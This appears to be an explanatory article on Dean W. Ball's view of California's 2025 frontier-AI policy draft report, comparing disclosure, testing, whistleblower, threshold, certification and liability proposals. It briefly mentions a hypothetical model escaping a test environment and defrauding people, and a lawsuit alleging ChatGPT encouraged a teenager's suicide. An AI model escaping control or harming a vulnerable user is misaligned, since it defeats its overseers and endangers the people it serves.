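# Dean W. Ball's assessment of California's 2025 draft report on frontier AI policy

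## The SB 1047 veto and what the draft report proposed

California is home to many of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and since 2024 its legislators have tried to write safety rules for them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the best-known early attempt, a bill numbered SB 1047, and then asked three scholars for advice. On 18 March 2025 they published a draft report on what the state's policy might contain. Dean W. Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, welcomed the draft.

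Ball worked at the time at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025), from the technology news site SiliconANGLE, described him as a notable critic of SB 1047 who welcomed the veto, and quoted his post calling the draft a "promising step". He made this first judgement before he worked for the federal government or an AI developer. He moved to the White House later in 2025, then to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and in 2026 to OpenAI.

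### From the veto to the draft

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes involving the largest AI models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, submit to yearly outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose breach of these duties led to catastrophic harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later singled out the shutdown duty when it compared the bill with its successor, SB 53.

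Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. CalMatters reported that he argued the bill would curtail innovation, and SiliconANGLE reported that he wanted a fuller assessment of AI's risks before legislators tried again. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, even though smaller ones might prove as dangerous.

He asked three people to help the state find an approach to generative AI that supported its use and set guardrails against material risks: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The Office of the Governor of California, in *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), stressed that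 the analysis should be empirical and "science-based". In December 2024 the three, working as the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024), announced that they would take public comments on a draft and expected to finish by summer 2025.

About two dozen outside experts reviewed the draft, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and advocate of AI safety, and Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the software company Databricks who had argued against SB 1047. The working group did not endorse any bill, although CalMatters counted 30 AI bills before the Legislature that spring. Comments closed on 8 April 2025. The group received more than 60 submissions and published its final report on 17 June.

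Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) revised every main section of the draft for the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and listed their changes. Most were additions or shifts of emphasis, and the final report is the fullest statement of the working group's case.

### The case for acting early

The working group started from what an international panel of experts led by Bengio had called the "evidence dilemma". Rules made early, on thin evidence, may turn out ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late, especially if the abilities of AI models jump suddenly. SiliconANGLE reported that the group conceded in the draft that the evidence on AI's use in cyberattacks and biological weapons was "inconclusive".

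The draft report proposed widening what counts as evidence. In medicine, policymakers can often demand randomised trials, but the science of testing AI models is too young for that. Bommasani and colleagues therefore accept forecasts, simulations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and comparisons with past technologies alongside observed harm. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. That comparison is limited, because physicists could calculate the effects of a bomb from a well-tested theory, and nothing comparable exists for AI. As a restraint, the group also says policymakers should look at *marginal* risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

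By June the authors thought the evidence had grown stronger, and they added several paragraphs on it. They cited OpenAI's o3 model, which outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the company could not rule out a need for them.

The argument also concerned who holds the evidence. Robust studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. In 1954 cigarette makers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while privately funding research that confirmed the danger. The first warning on packets, in 1966, was a single line, and the companies had lobbied against anything stronger. Lawsuits eventually revealed what the companies knew. A 1998 settlement required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

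The energy industry provides a parallel. In a 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute, researchers linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and judged a 25% increase in its concentration by 2000 realistic. ExxonMobil researchers later modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. This case supports the working group's argument better than the nuclear one because simulations did predict a harm that nobody had yet observed. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from it that outsiders must be able to check a company's account of its own risks. They say they are not suggesting that AI developers share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and the two histories are not evidence that AI developers are misusing private knowledge as those companies did.

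The third point was that early choices are hard to reverse. Engineers designed the internet's first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. As early as 1976, an article documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines online, and it compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses remained, and by the time the network had become commercial it was too late to secure its foundations. Bommasani and colleagues grant that AI differs in important ways, since developers can test a model in isolation and have more control over its release. A badly chosen statutory rule can also become as entrenched as a badly chosen protocol, and much of the group's advice on thresholds is about avoiding that.

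The draft tied this to a warning, quoted by SiliconANGLE, that "if those who speculate about the most extreme risks are right", the cost of inaction is "extremely high". The final report changed "those who speculate about" to "those whose analysis points to". In both versions, the group declined to say whether those people were right.

### Disclosure and outside checks

The working group summed up its approach as "trust but verify", meaning that developers should publish more about their models and others should be able to test what they publish. Bommasani and colleagues name five subjects on which the public knows too little. For most of these, they cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed.

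- **Data acquisition.** Developers should explain how they obtained their training data, whether by crawling the web, buying licences or paying people to produce it. The average score was 32%.
- **Safety practices.** They should describe the risks they have identified and what they do about them. They scored 47% on risks and 31% on remedies.
- **Security.** They should show how they protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft by outsiders or staff.
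- **Testing before release.** They should publish results and say how much time and access outside testers had, and who paid them.
- **Downstream impact.** Someone should report how widely people use each model and for what. The average score was 15%, the worst of any area.

On the last point, the draft report proposes looking beyond developers to the companies that host models for download or use, because the maker of a freely downloadable model may be unable to track it.

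The group thinks disclosure should usually be public, since journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm. Sensitive material could go to a government agency or a certified auditor instead. The group expects little conflict with trade secrets or security for now. It argues that the industry's practices are so immature that companies could disclose much more without giving up anything of value, and that they already produce most of the information for internal use. The final report adds that compulsory disclosure can raise free-speech problems under the First Amendment, and that courts are more likely to uphold a mandate confined to "purely factual and uncontroversial" information.

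The group wants third-party evaluation, or testing by people outside the company, mainly because developers cannot publish what they do not know. Thousands of outsiders are willing to look for flaws, and they have more varied backgrounds than a company's own staff and no commercial tie to the result. But many developers' terms of service forbid this research, so testers risk losing access to the model or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a *safe harbour*, a promise of legal protection for good-faith testing like that given to cybersecurity researchers. The working group took up the idea, and in June it clarified that the protection would cover researchers, not developers.

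It also wanted a channel for sharing testers' findings. A trick that defeats one language model's safeguards often works on others, so reporting it to a single developer leaves the others exposed. The group did not name a body to carry out evaluations or specify how often they should happen. In the final report, it suggested that states could draw on the testing expertise of federal institutions.

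Whistleblower protection bars employers from retaliating against people who report wrongdoing, and it covers problems that disclosure and testing miss. The group mostly set out options for this protection. Extending it to contractors would increase accountability, but companies would have to build extra reporting channels. The final report discusses non-employees more than the draft did.

The group observed that existing whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, while a developer might do something dangerous that no law forbids. The draft's example was conduct that broke the company's own policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments from the Institute for Law & AI, warned that legislators could read this as a condition for protection, which would give companies a reason to adopt weak policies. The final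 report's example still pairs risk with a breach of company policy, but the report also suggests covering "a broader range of activities" reported in good faith.

### Reporting incidents

Even a careful developer will miss some dangers until a model is in use, so the working group proposed *adverse event reporting*, a system for collecting accounts of harm after release, like those for vaccine reactions and aircraft incidents. Readers of the draft differed on how firmly it recommended one. CalMatters wrote that the group wanted lawmakers to consider whether a system for notifying the government was needed, while the advocacy group TCAI, in *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report*, read it as favouring a requirement.

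The final report describes a government-run reporting system in which developers would have to report and users could choose to. Reports would go to agencies that already oversee the relevant field, so that existing law could address many of the problems without a new AI regulator. Developers that tested a model thoroughly before release and published a summary might be exempt from reporting.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms and widening it as reports come in, because systems with loose criteria have filled up with trivial reports. They stressed this recommendation more in June than in March. They acknowledge that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as studies of adverse drug reactions have found, and that reviewing reports is expensive. The federal cybersecurity agency's programme for mandatory incident reports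 is estimated to cost several billion dollars over ten years.

### Deciding which models to cover

All of these duties need a rule for when they apply, usually a threshold. In AI policy, legislators have mostly used compute thresholds, which are based on the number of calculations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25. Bommasani and colleagues compare four possible bases for a threshold.

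| What the threshold measures | Example | The working group's view |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Generally undesirable |
| Cost | Training compute | Usable as a first filter, but not alone |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Promising, if people can agree on which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Promising, but developers may lack the figures |

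The draft report starts from the principle that the measure used to decide whom a law covers should match the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups can exempt small firms, and one worried about misuse can look at what a model can do. For frontier models, though, headcount is a misleading measure. A small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a hugely influential model, while a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

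Practical considerations conflict with the starting rule. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, so they know early whether the law applies. Test results are available only after the model exists, and data on its impact only after release, which is too late for any duty about how to train it. Compute is also fairly easy to measure, and data centre operators may be able to verify it. But it is a weak guide to risk because it doesn't reflect how people distribute and use the model. Developers are also shifting computation from training to when a model answers questions, which a training threshold doesn't count. The group's compromise was to use compute, if at all, as an easy way to find models that deserve a closer look.

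The draft already favored combining compute with other measures over a test based on the developer. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) agreed in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a companion set of comments from the Institute for Law & AI. The June revision criticized relying on compute alone more strongly, adding that better algorithms now achieve the same performance with fewer calculations and that *distillation*, training one model on another's outputs, makes the number of calculations harder to interpret.

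In both versions of the report, the group wanted officials to be able to revise the thresholds, and the final report recommends that they be able to replace the measure itself as well as the number. By contrast, Arnold and Bernardo noted that the final version of SB 1047 provided only for adjusting for inflation.

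## Ball's view of the draft and its main recommendations

Ball's verdict on the draft was short and favourable. *California’s surprisingly good AI policy report*, a March 2025 issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, quoted him calling the draft "good" and "solid" but reported that he disliked the part on compute thresholds. According to the same issue, the recommendations sounded a lot like the vetoed SB 1047, so Ball's approval is surprising because he was one of that bill's best-known critics.

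Transformer did not report Ball's reasons, but he wrote and spoke about disclosure, whistleblowers and outside checks before and after the draft appeared. He was not commenting on the draft in those statements, but they show how much of it he already believed.

### Disclosure and whistleblowers

Ball opposed SB 1047 but accepted one of the ideas behind it. On Lawfare's podcast after the veto, he said that transparency about safety plans was a good idea and would help clarify the standard of reasonable care. Courts use that standard in negligence cases to judge whether a defendant took the precautions that a careful person in the same position would have taken. Because AI development has few settled practices to compare a developer's conduct with, published safety plans would give courts a starting point.

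In October 2024, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had supported SB 1047, proposed four requirements for frontier developers in an essay for *Time*. The first was to tell the public when a model still in development reaches a major new capability. The working group asked more narrowly for the results of tests before release. A company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and only Ball and Kokotajlo's rule would require the company to tell outsiders about it during that time.

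The second requirement was to publish the goals and principles that a company trains its models to follow. None of the working group's five subjects for disclosure matches this. The third was to publish *safety cases*, which are reasoned arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe. This overlaps with the group's request that developers describe their risks and remedies, but it is more demanding because a safety case must reach a conclusion that outsiders can challenge. The fourth was legal protection for whistleblowers. The two proposals shared this aim, although the working group mostly set out options for legislators to choose from.

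The working group also asked about matters missing from the *Time* list, such as how developers obtain training data and protect model weights from theft. Ball (2025) came closer to the group's range of topics in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a long proposal published that April. He listed seven safeguards for which only a developer could take primary responsibility. One was to inform the public about a model's characteristics, test results and risks, and how the company manages those risks. Another was to share figures on how people use models, so that economists could study the effect on jobs. This resembles the working group's request for data on downstream impact.

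Ball also wanted developers to let the government test models for national security risks before release. He wanted them to monitor for illicit requests and make models harder to trick into ignoring their safeguards. He admitted that developers of freely downloadable models often cannot monitor requests and cannot guarantee that safeguards will hold, since anyone who has the weights can remove them, often with little computing power. He thought the benefits of such models probably outweighed the added risk for the time being, but that this could change.

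Ball supported compulsory transparency but preferred that Congress impose it. Later in 2025 he drafted a federal bill that included a disclosure duty, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Its stated purposes were to ensure transparency in frontier AI, to reinforce the common law as a means of holding developers accountable, and to set a three-year "national learning period" that would avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules. In *Be It Enacted*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in October 2025, he argued for a federal law that would override state AI laws.

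### Private certifiers

Ball's plan for third-party evaluation was more elaborate than the working group's. In his April 2025 paper, he proposed that a legislature create a commission to license private bodies. Each body would write technical standards for safety and security, certify developers that met them, and audit those developers annually. Developers would join voluntarily. In return, if someone else misused a certified developer's model, the people harmed could not sue the developer for compensation under tort law.

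A developer that acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would lose this protection. The protection would not cover a company's own use of its models, so if a model escaped from a test environment and began defrauding people, the victims could still sue. Civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply. Ball was open to weaker versions, such as protection only for incidents causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that figure, a court might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims try to prove otherwise.

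Ball took much of the design from *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, companies must have a regulator but can choose which one. Ball made having one optional because he wanted private certification to compete with ordinary liability law. The drawback is that a developer with poor safety practices can stay outside the system and risk being sued instead.

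Ball argued against having a government agency do the certifying. Nobody yet knows how to measure the safety of AI systems well, he said, so it would be better for several bodies to try different methods. He also worried that a single regulator would give lawyers, doctors, teachers and other organised professions whose income AI threatens one place to lobby for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI model's work. Finally, an agency might lack money. His example was the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls on AI chips. It has too little funding and relies on outdated computer systems, even though both parties often back those controls.

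Competition among certifiers creates a danger that developers will choose the most lenient one. Ball proposed letting the commission revoke a certifier's licence, which would remove the protection of every developer that body had certified. A careful company would then avoid a lax certifier, since an accident at a rival with the same certifier could expose it to lawsuits. Ball calls this a "blunt instrument". The problem would be worst if most of the industry used the same certifier, because revoking its licence would punish many companies that had done nothing wrong, and officials might hesitate to do it.

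Certifiers would also need staff who understand frontier models, and many such people have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Ball suggested making staff sell their shares, barring recent industry employees from certifiers' boards, or capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

The working group wanted many independent researchers to look for flaws, and its safe harbour would protect them from the companies whose models they test. Ball's safe harbour would instead protect the companies from legal claims by people harmed by misuse of their models. The researchers would produce evidence but have no power to act on it, while Ball's certifiers could withdraw a valuable legal benefit, though only from developers that had volunteered. The two ideas are compatible, since a certifier could, for example, require the developers it approves to allow independent testing.

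Both Ball and the working group wanted companies to share safety findings with each other. Ball pointed out that rivals who share information directly may attract an antitrust investigation, and they may not trust a regulator with commercial secrets. He thought a neutral private body could handle the sharing better and cited the Frontier Model Forum, which announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. But the forum is an association of AI developers, so it is a weak example of the independence he demanded of certifiers.

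In Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, Ball announced that he was taking a consulting role at Fathom, a nonprofit working on AI governance, to research the idea. Fathom later urged the California Legislature, in its comment on the draft, to consider opt-in certification by private bodies authorised by the state. A California bill, SB 813, contained a similar scheme. According to The Dispatch, the attorney general would license the certifiers, and developers that met their standards would be protected from tort claims over improper or harmful use of their systems.

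In the essay announcing his role, Ball conceded that private governance means trusting the AI field to help govern itself, which he called a risk worth taking. To reduce the risk, he asked for clear transparency rules and government oversight of the private bodies. His own system therefore needed the kind of public disclosure that the working group recommended.

Ball argued less carefully for delaying other rules. He compared much of AI policy to debating environmental permits aboard a spacecraft bound for Mars before the crew has worked out how to produce food and water. One reader commented on the essay that permits would quickly become a priority if somebody planned to pour toxic chemicals into the colony's water supply. This is a good objection, because supporters of frontier AI rules think some of those rules are needed to prevent deaths.

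### His objections to SB 1047

Ball went into AI policy to resist regulation. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *One Down, Many To Go* (2024), he recalled fearing in 2023 that governments would use AI as a pretext to extend their power over the digital world. He also helped write a draft federal bill, announced in the newsletter From the New World, that would have stopped states from passing laws like SB 1047.

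By April 2025, Ball's main argument against SB 1047 concerned liability. The bill relied on negligence law, so judges and juries would have decided, after something went wrong, whether a developer had taken enough care. Ball objected to making a company pay for what its customers did, though he accepted lawsuits over its own accidents.

Ball compared AI to the telephone and electricity networks. Someone who loses money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, although a power company can be liable if a badly maintained line starts a fire. American law protects providers of such basic technologies because people can misuse them in so many ways, and controls the dangers through statutes and regulation. Ball thought the problem would be worse with AI, because negligence depends on whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and almost any human wrongdoing is a foreseeable use of intelligence.

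In 2025 Senator Wiener introduced SB 222, which would have let victims of that January's Los Angeles fires sue fossil fuel companies on the theory that their products had changed the climate. Ball saw the bill as proof that lawyers can trace an enormous range of harms back to the maker of a basic technology. The working group also used the oil industry as a warning, but it was concerned with how long the companies had kept what they knew from the public.

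Ball also had practical objections. Developers can always guard a model on their own servers more closely than one that anybody can download. A court might therefore find fault with every downloadable model, however careful its maker had been. Claimants also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example was Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on Anthropic's models and sold with few safeguards. If a business using Manus had injured someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, whatever its share of the blame.

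Even successful claims compensate people inefficiently. Ball cited estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. He also feared that a single bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

The comparison with telephones and electricity is the weakest part of this argument. A power company cannot supply electricity that works only for lawful uses, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse some requests and can watch for suspicious use. Ball assumes this in his own list of safeguards. He also rejected the view that government should only punish people who misuse AI. Under that approach, he wrote, if criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to chase each case while the developer had little duty to prevent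 the next. He concluded that any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful part of the cost. His dispute with SB 1047 was therefore about who should set the standard of care, and when.

This helps explain how Ball could welcome the draft. Its main recommendations were disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. They did not include a new ground for suing developers over their customers' misuse, a duty to be able to shut models down, or a central AI regulator. The working group shared much of SB 1047's purpose, but Ball's strongest objections were to methods the group had not recommended.

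Ball and the working group still differed over the danger of moving too slowly. The working group used the early internet to argue that a lack of rules can become permanent, while Ball feared regulating too early. When 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with an interview podcast, asked why he opposed most AI regulation despite his own worries about the technology, he replied that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" and bring about the outcome people were trying to avoid. Disclosure is one of the few policies that addresses both fears, since it produces evidence early and commits a government to little else.

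## Where Ball and other readers of the draft disagreed

Ball's one reported complaint about the draft concerned compute thresholds, but other readers had different complaints. Ten days after the draft appeared, Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel’s Report* (2025) described a division among people who want strict rules for AI developers. Some safety groups backed proposals such as outside audits, while other critics wanted tougher compliance rules. The commenters openly disagreed with the working group, but their disagreements with Ball mostly have to be inferred by comparing texts, because he and they were not responding to each other.

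### Regulating models or companies

Ball had doubted compute thresholds since at least October 2024, when he published the post "Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds". He made his fullest argument three weeks after the final report, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which proposed that frontier AI laws should apply to large AI companies instead of particular models. The Carnegie Endowment, whose president Cuéllar co-led the working group, published the paper, and Ball and Ramakrishnan thank Cuéllar for his comments. The paper explains Ball's objections to thresholds of this kind, although it was not written as a reply to the draft.

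Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on rough proxies for danger, but they think training compute is becoming a worse one. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why compute used to work as a proxy. For several years, developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Regulators could track the chips and energy this required and roughly predict how capable the resulting model would be.

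In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better on many tasks with more time to reason. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan say o1-mini almost certainly fell outside SB 1047, which set its threshold at 10^26 operations.

They also think training compute is getting harder to define. Should a developer count the computation it used to generate artificial training data, or a training run that failed? If a model keeps learning after release, does all of its use count as training? States could answer differently, so a model might fall under the law in one state but not in another. Ball had raised a related problem in April 2025, when he wrote that developers update their models almost weekly, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

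Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It could impose duties that have little to do with any single model, such as protecting secret algorithms from theft and screening staff who might sabotage safety systems. It could also address models that may not be very dangerous alone but could be together, such as a company's highly capable AI agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and its weaker model that does.

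Arnold and Bernardo side with the draft in preferring compute thresholds to developer thresholds for now. They accept that extra computation at the time of use improves results, but argue that if two models get the same amount, the one with more training compute tends to do better. They conclude that the models with the most training compute are still the most likely to develop new dangerous abilities. They also think the problems of definition are manageable, because models usually differ so much in compute that a developer will know which side of the threshold its model is on.

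Arnold and Bernardo would use compute as a first filter and then test what the selected models can do, since ability is a better guide to risk than compute. Transformer's October 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a filter, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model, which many start-ups could not afford. Arnold and Bernardo also want a competent body to review the threshold regularly, under a clause limiting how far that body can extend the law.

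Ball and Ramakrishnan object to having dangerous abilities trigger regulation, because a company could then avoid regulation by not looking for them. This is a good argument against relying on capability tests alone, but a weaker one against Arnold and Bernardo's plan, in which passing the compute filter leads to testing.

The working group's case against developer thresholds only partly applies to a spending threshold. Its case was mainly about headcount, which could capture a large company that is only experimenting with AI. Such a company would not spend $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose models, so a threshold set at that level would exclude it. But a spending threshold could also miss the group's other example, a small company with a hugely influential model.

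### How each rule would treat a small model

A hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is poor at finding software flaws when it answers quickly. With a hundred times more computation per question, it finds flaws that criminals could use to break into a hospital's network. The table shows how four rules would treat the model if its developer spent $3 billion or $300 million a year on AI research and development.

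| Rule | $3 billion developer | $300 million developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Compute filter at 10^26, then capability tests | No test required | No test required |
| Compute above 10^26, or similar ability | Applies if a test reveals the ability | Applies if a test reveals the ability |
| Spending above $1 billion | Applies | Does not apply |

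The European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 would cover this model, but also many less capable ones. The third rule comes from versions of SB 1047, and Transformer calls it "a bit of a fudge". Somebody has to test a model below the threshold to discover that it should be treated as if it were above it, and has to give the model as much computation as a determined criminal would. Transformer also suggests counting the computation a model uses when answering, but that depends on the customer as well as the developer, so it is hard to know before release.

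The spending rule works best for the large developer because it applies before anyone knows what the model can do, though the company would still have to run the right test. The rule fails completely for the small developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that if dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, they "do not have any very good answer" to how the law should treat those companies.

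They also discuss a compromise, which they call "well worth considering", in which a company that trains even one model above 10^26 operations takes on duties covering all its activities. The two sides are closer than their preferred thresholds suggest, because this compromise would cover the small model in the example if its developer had also trained a larger one, and would keep the early warning that Arnold and Bernardo value.

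A public record of the first models to pass agreed tests of dangerous capabilities would help decide between the spending rule and the compute filter, if it included each model's training compute, its compute per answer and its developer's spending. The record would count against the spending rule if many of the models came from small companies, and against the compute filter if many came from large companies but were trained with little compute.

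### Whistleblowers

The comments on whistleblower protection criticized the working group and had little to do with Ball, who had called for legal protection himself. Bullock and Arnold warned against tying protection to breaches of company policy and instead proposed a test from federal law, which protects a worker who "reasonably believes" that a disclosure shows a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

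They also noted that the draft overlooked California's existing law, which already protects employees who report lawbreaking to a government agency or inside their company. A new law that only repeated this for AI workers would add almost nothing. They wanted the state to set up a secure hotline or office for reports about AI, with procedures for acting on them. Without these, workers might risk their careers to report problems that nobody in government knew how to handle.

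AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* responded to the finished 52-page report. The group welcomed the support for good-faith reports about risks that break no law, but compared the rest unfavourably with the European Union's whistleblowing directive:

- **Deadlines.** The directive sets limits of seven days for acknowledging a report and three months for giving feedback. The working group recommended none.
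- **Penalties.** California's civil penalty is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, while staff at frontier developers often earn several hundred thousand dollars a year.
- **Proof.** In California, a worker must show that the report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, which is difficult without seeing internal messages. The Initiative says that in the EU the company must prove it did not retaliate.
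- **Going public.** The directive protects people who speak publicly after other channels fail. The working group did not discuss this.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative also rejected the working group's concern that covering contractors would be costly. Most of the affected companies already operate under the EU directive, which covers suppliers, shareholders and unpaid advisers as well as staff. This is a strong point, because a company with a reporting channel for Europe can open it to Californians fairly cheaply. The Initiative's claim that insiders don't know their rights has less support, since it relies on the Initiative's own unpublished survey and on anecdotes, and the article gives no figures. Comparing the number of reports, offices' response times and rates of employer retaliation in Europe and California would show whether the stricter rules work better.

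### Testing and disclosure

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, praised the draft and asked for more detail. It warned of "transparency-washing", in which companies publish token disclosures that don't make them more accountable. A developer that rates a model's overall risk as "low" or "medium", for instance, tells outside experts very little. CDT wanted developers to publish enough about their tests for others to criticise and repeat them, and to explain how they decide a model is safe enough to release.

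One of CDT's examples was a test of OpenAI's o3-mini on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. According to Transformer, OpenAI reported a score of 32%, but the research group Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computation per answer or a different subset of the problems. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without those details, and any law that relied on capability tests would have to specify them.

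CDT also noticed that the draft left out pre-release testing by independent evaluators. The draft's safe harbour would protect outside researchers but would not give them early access to a model. CDT asked the working group to consider how to encourage developers to grant that access to qualified testers. Ball's list of safeguards included early access for the government, to test for national security risks. This difference appears only when the two texts are compared, and it matters most for dangers that a security agency might not look for.

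CDT and Ball separately concluded that developers should report at regular intervals. CDT observed that developers increasingly release small updates that don't individually seem to deserve a full safety report but can together change a model considerably. It suggested updating reports on a schedule as well as at major releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan later proposed regular disclosures too, with extra ones for major decisions made between scheduled disclosures, so that nobody would have to define a "new model". Comparing the risks found in scheduled reports with those found in release reports would show whether the extra paperwork is worthwhile.

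### Who pays for harm

The draft said little about who should pay when an AI model hurts someone. Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold, in comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, thought this was a serious gap. The draft suggested encouraging insurance, but they argued that a company has no reason to insure against harm it doesn't expect to pay for.

They also drew a different lesson from the oil industry. They argued that climate science has been reasonably clear for decades, but that knowledge alone has not made companies cut emissions enough. A carbon price works by making polluters pay. Nobody can measure AI risk well enough to tax it in advance, but courts can make a developer pay after an accident. Liability suits a field where people disagree about the danger, because developers pay only if a disaster happens.

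Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, made a similar complaint about the final report. They feared that legislators would take its silence on liability as a sign that Newsom would veto another liability bill. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, noted that SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, did not focus on liability. Stein and Harris were less convincing when they cited scams and deepfakes as reasons to regret the loss of SB 1047, because by their own account that bill would have created liability only for mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million.

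They also wrote that other industries face this kind of accountability but AI does not. Ball disagreed about the law. In February 2025, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort liability probably applied to AI already and that courts were still working out how. In his view, if the working group said nothing, the question would be left to judges, which he considered the riskiest outcome for developers.

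Ball drew his reasons from the history in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*. In the mid-twentieth century, American judges began holding manufacturers responsible for injuries from their products even when they had been careful. Reformers expected companies to compete on safety. He thinks the change mainly produced lawsuits, drove many vaccine makers out of the market and made doctors' malpractice insurance much more expensive, while most injured people still won nothing.

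This history is a weaker guide to AI than Ball suggests. He later added a correction saying that since 1998 an influential guide for judges has treated design faults more like negligence, and SB 1047 also relied on negligence. Faults in AI models are usually design faults, since every copy of a model is the same.

As an alternative, Ball imagined AI systems negotiating contracts that divide risk between a developer and its business customers. He wanted developers to publish basic safety information so that customers could judge the risk they were accepting. One reader objected that the hard case is a bystander who never signed a contract. Ball had suggested that contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but a bystander has no say in the amount. Weil and Arnold would also let developers and customers divide costs by contract, but they made an exception for bystanders for this reason.

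Ball and these critics disagree most sharply about catastrophes. Weil and Arnold think the case for liability is especially strong for catastrophes because nobody yet knows which precautions to require. Ball thinks liability gives companies only a weak reason to prevent extreme harms, since managers tend to ignore losses that large. Evidence from other dangerous industries could help, particularly evidence on whether companies facing unlimited claims spend more on preventing rare disasters than companies with legal protection.

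Weil and Arnold also warned against giving developers legal protection in return for modest steps such as disclosure and outside review. They did not name Ball, and his certifiers would demand more. But under his plan too, a protected company would have less reason to do anything its certifier did not require. That spring, Ball endorsed a California bill based on this kind of exchange, according to Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*.

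Ball sounded more favourable to lawsuits in August 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged and helped their son. In Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, he called the case "the tort system working as designed". He wrote that the lawsuit had exposed a danger that legislators and safety researchers had largely overlooked, that of a chatbot too eager to please a troubled teenager. He now wanted a law that would guide judges without being a "liability shield", though he still feared that unchecked lawsuits could crush the American industry.

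Ramakrishnan favours a larger role for the courts. He and Ball note in their joint paper that they differ on whether AI rules should replace tort law or use it. In an article summarised by The ALI Adviser, a site of the American Law Institute, he argues that courts should let people sue when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a human did it, such as theft or deceit. He also thinks that, as a way of governing AI, tort law has basic defects that no new doctrine will fix.

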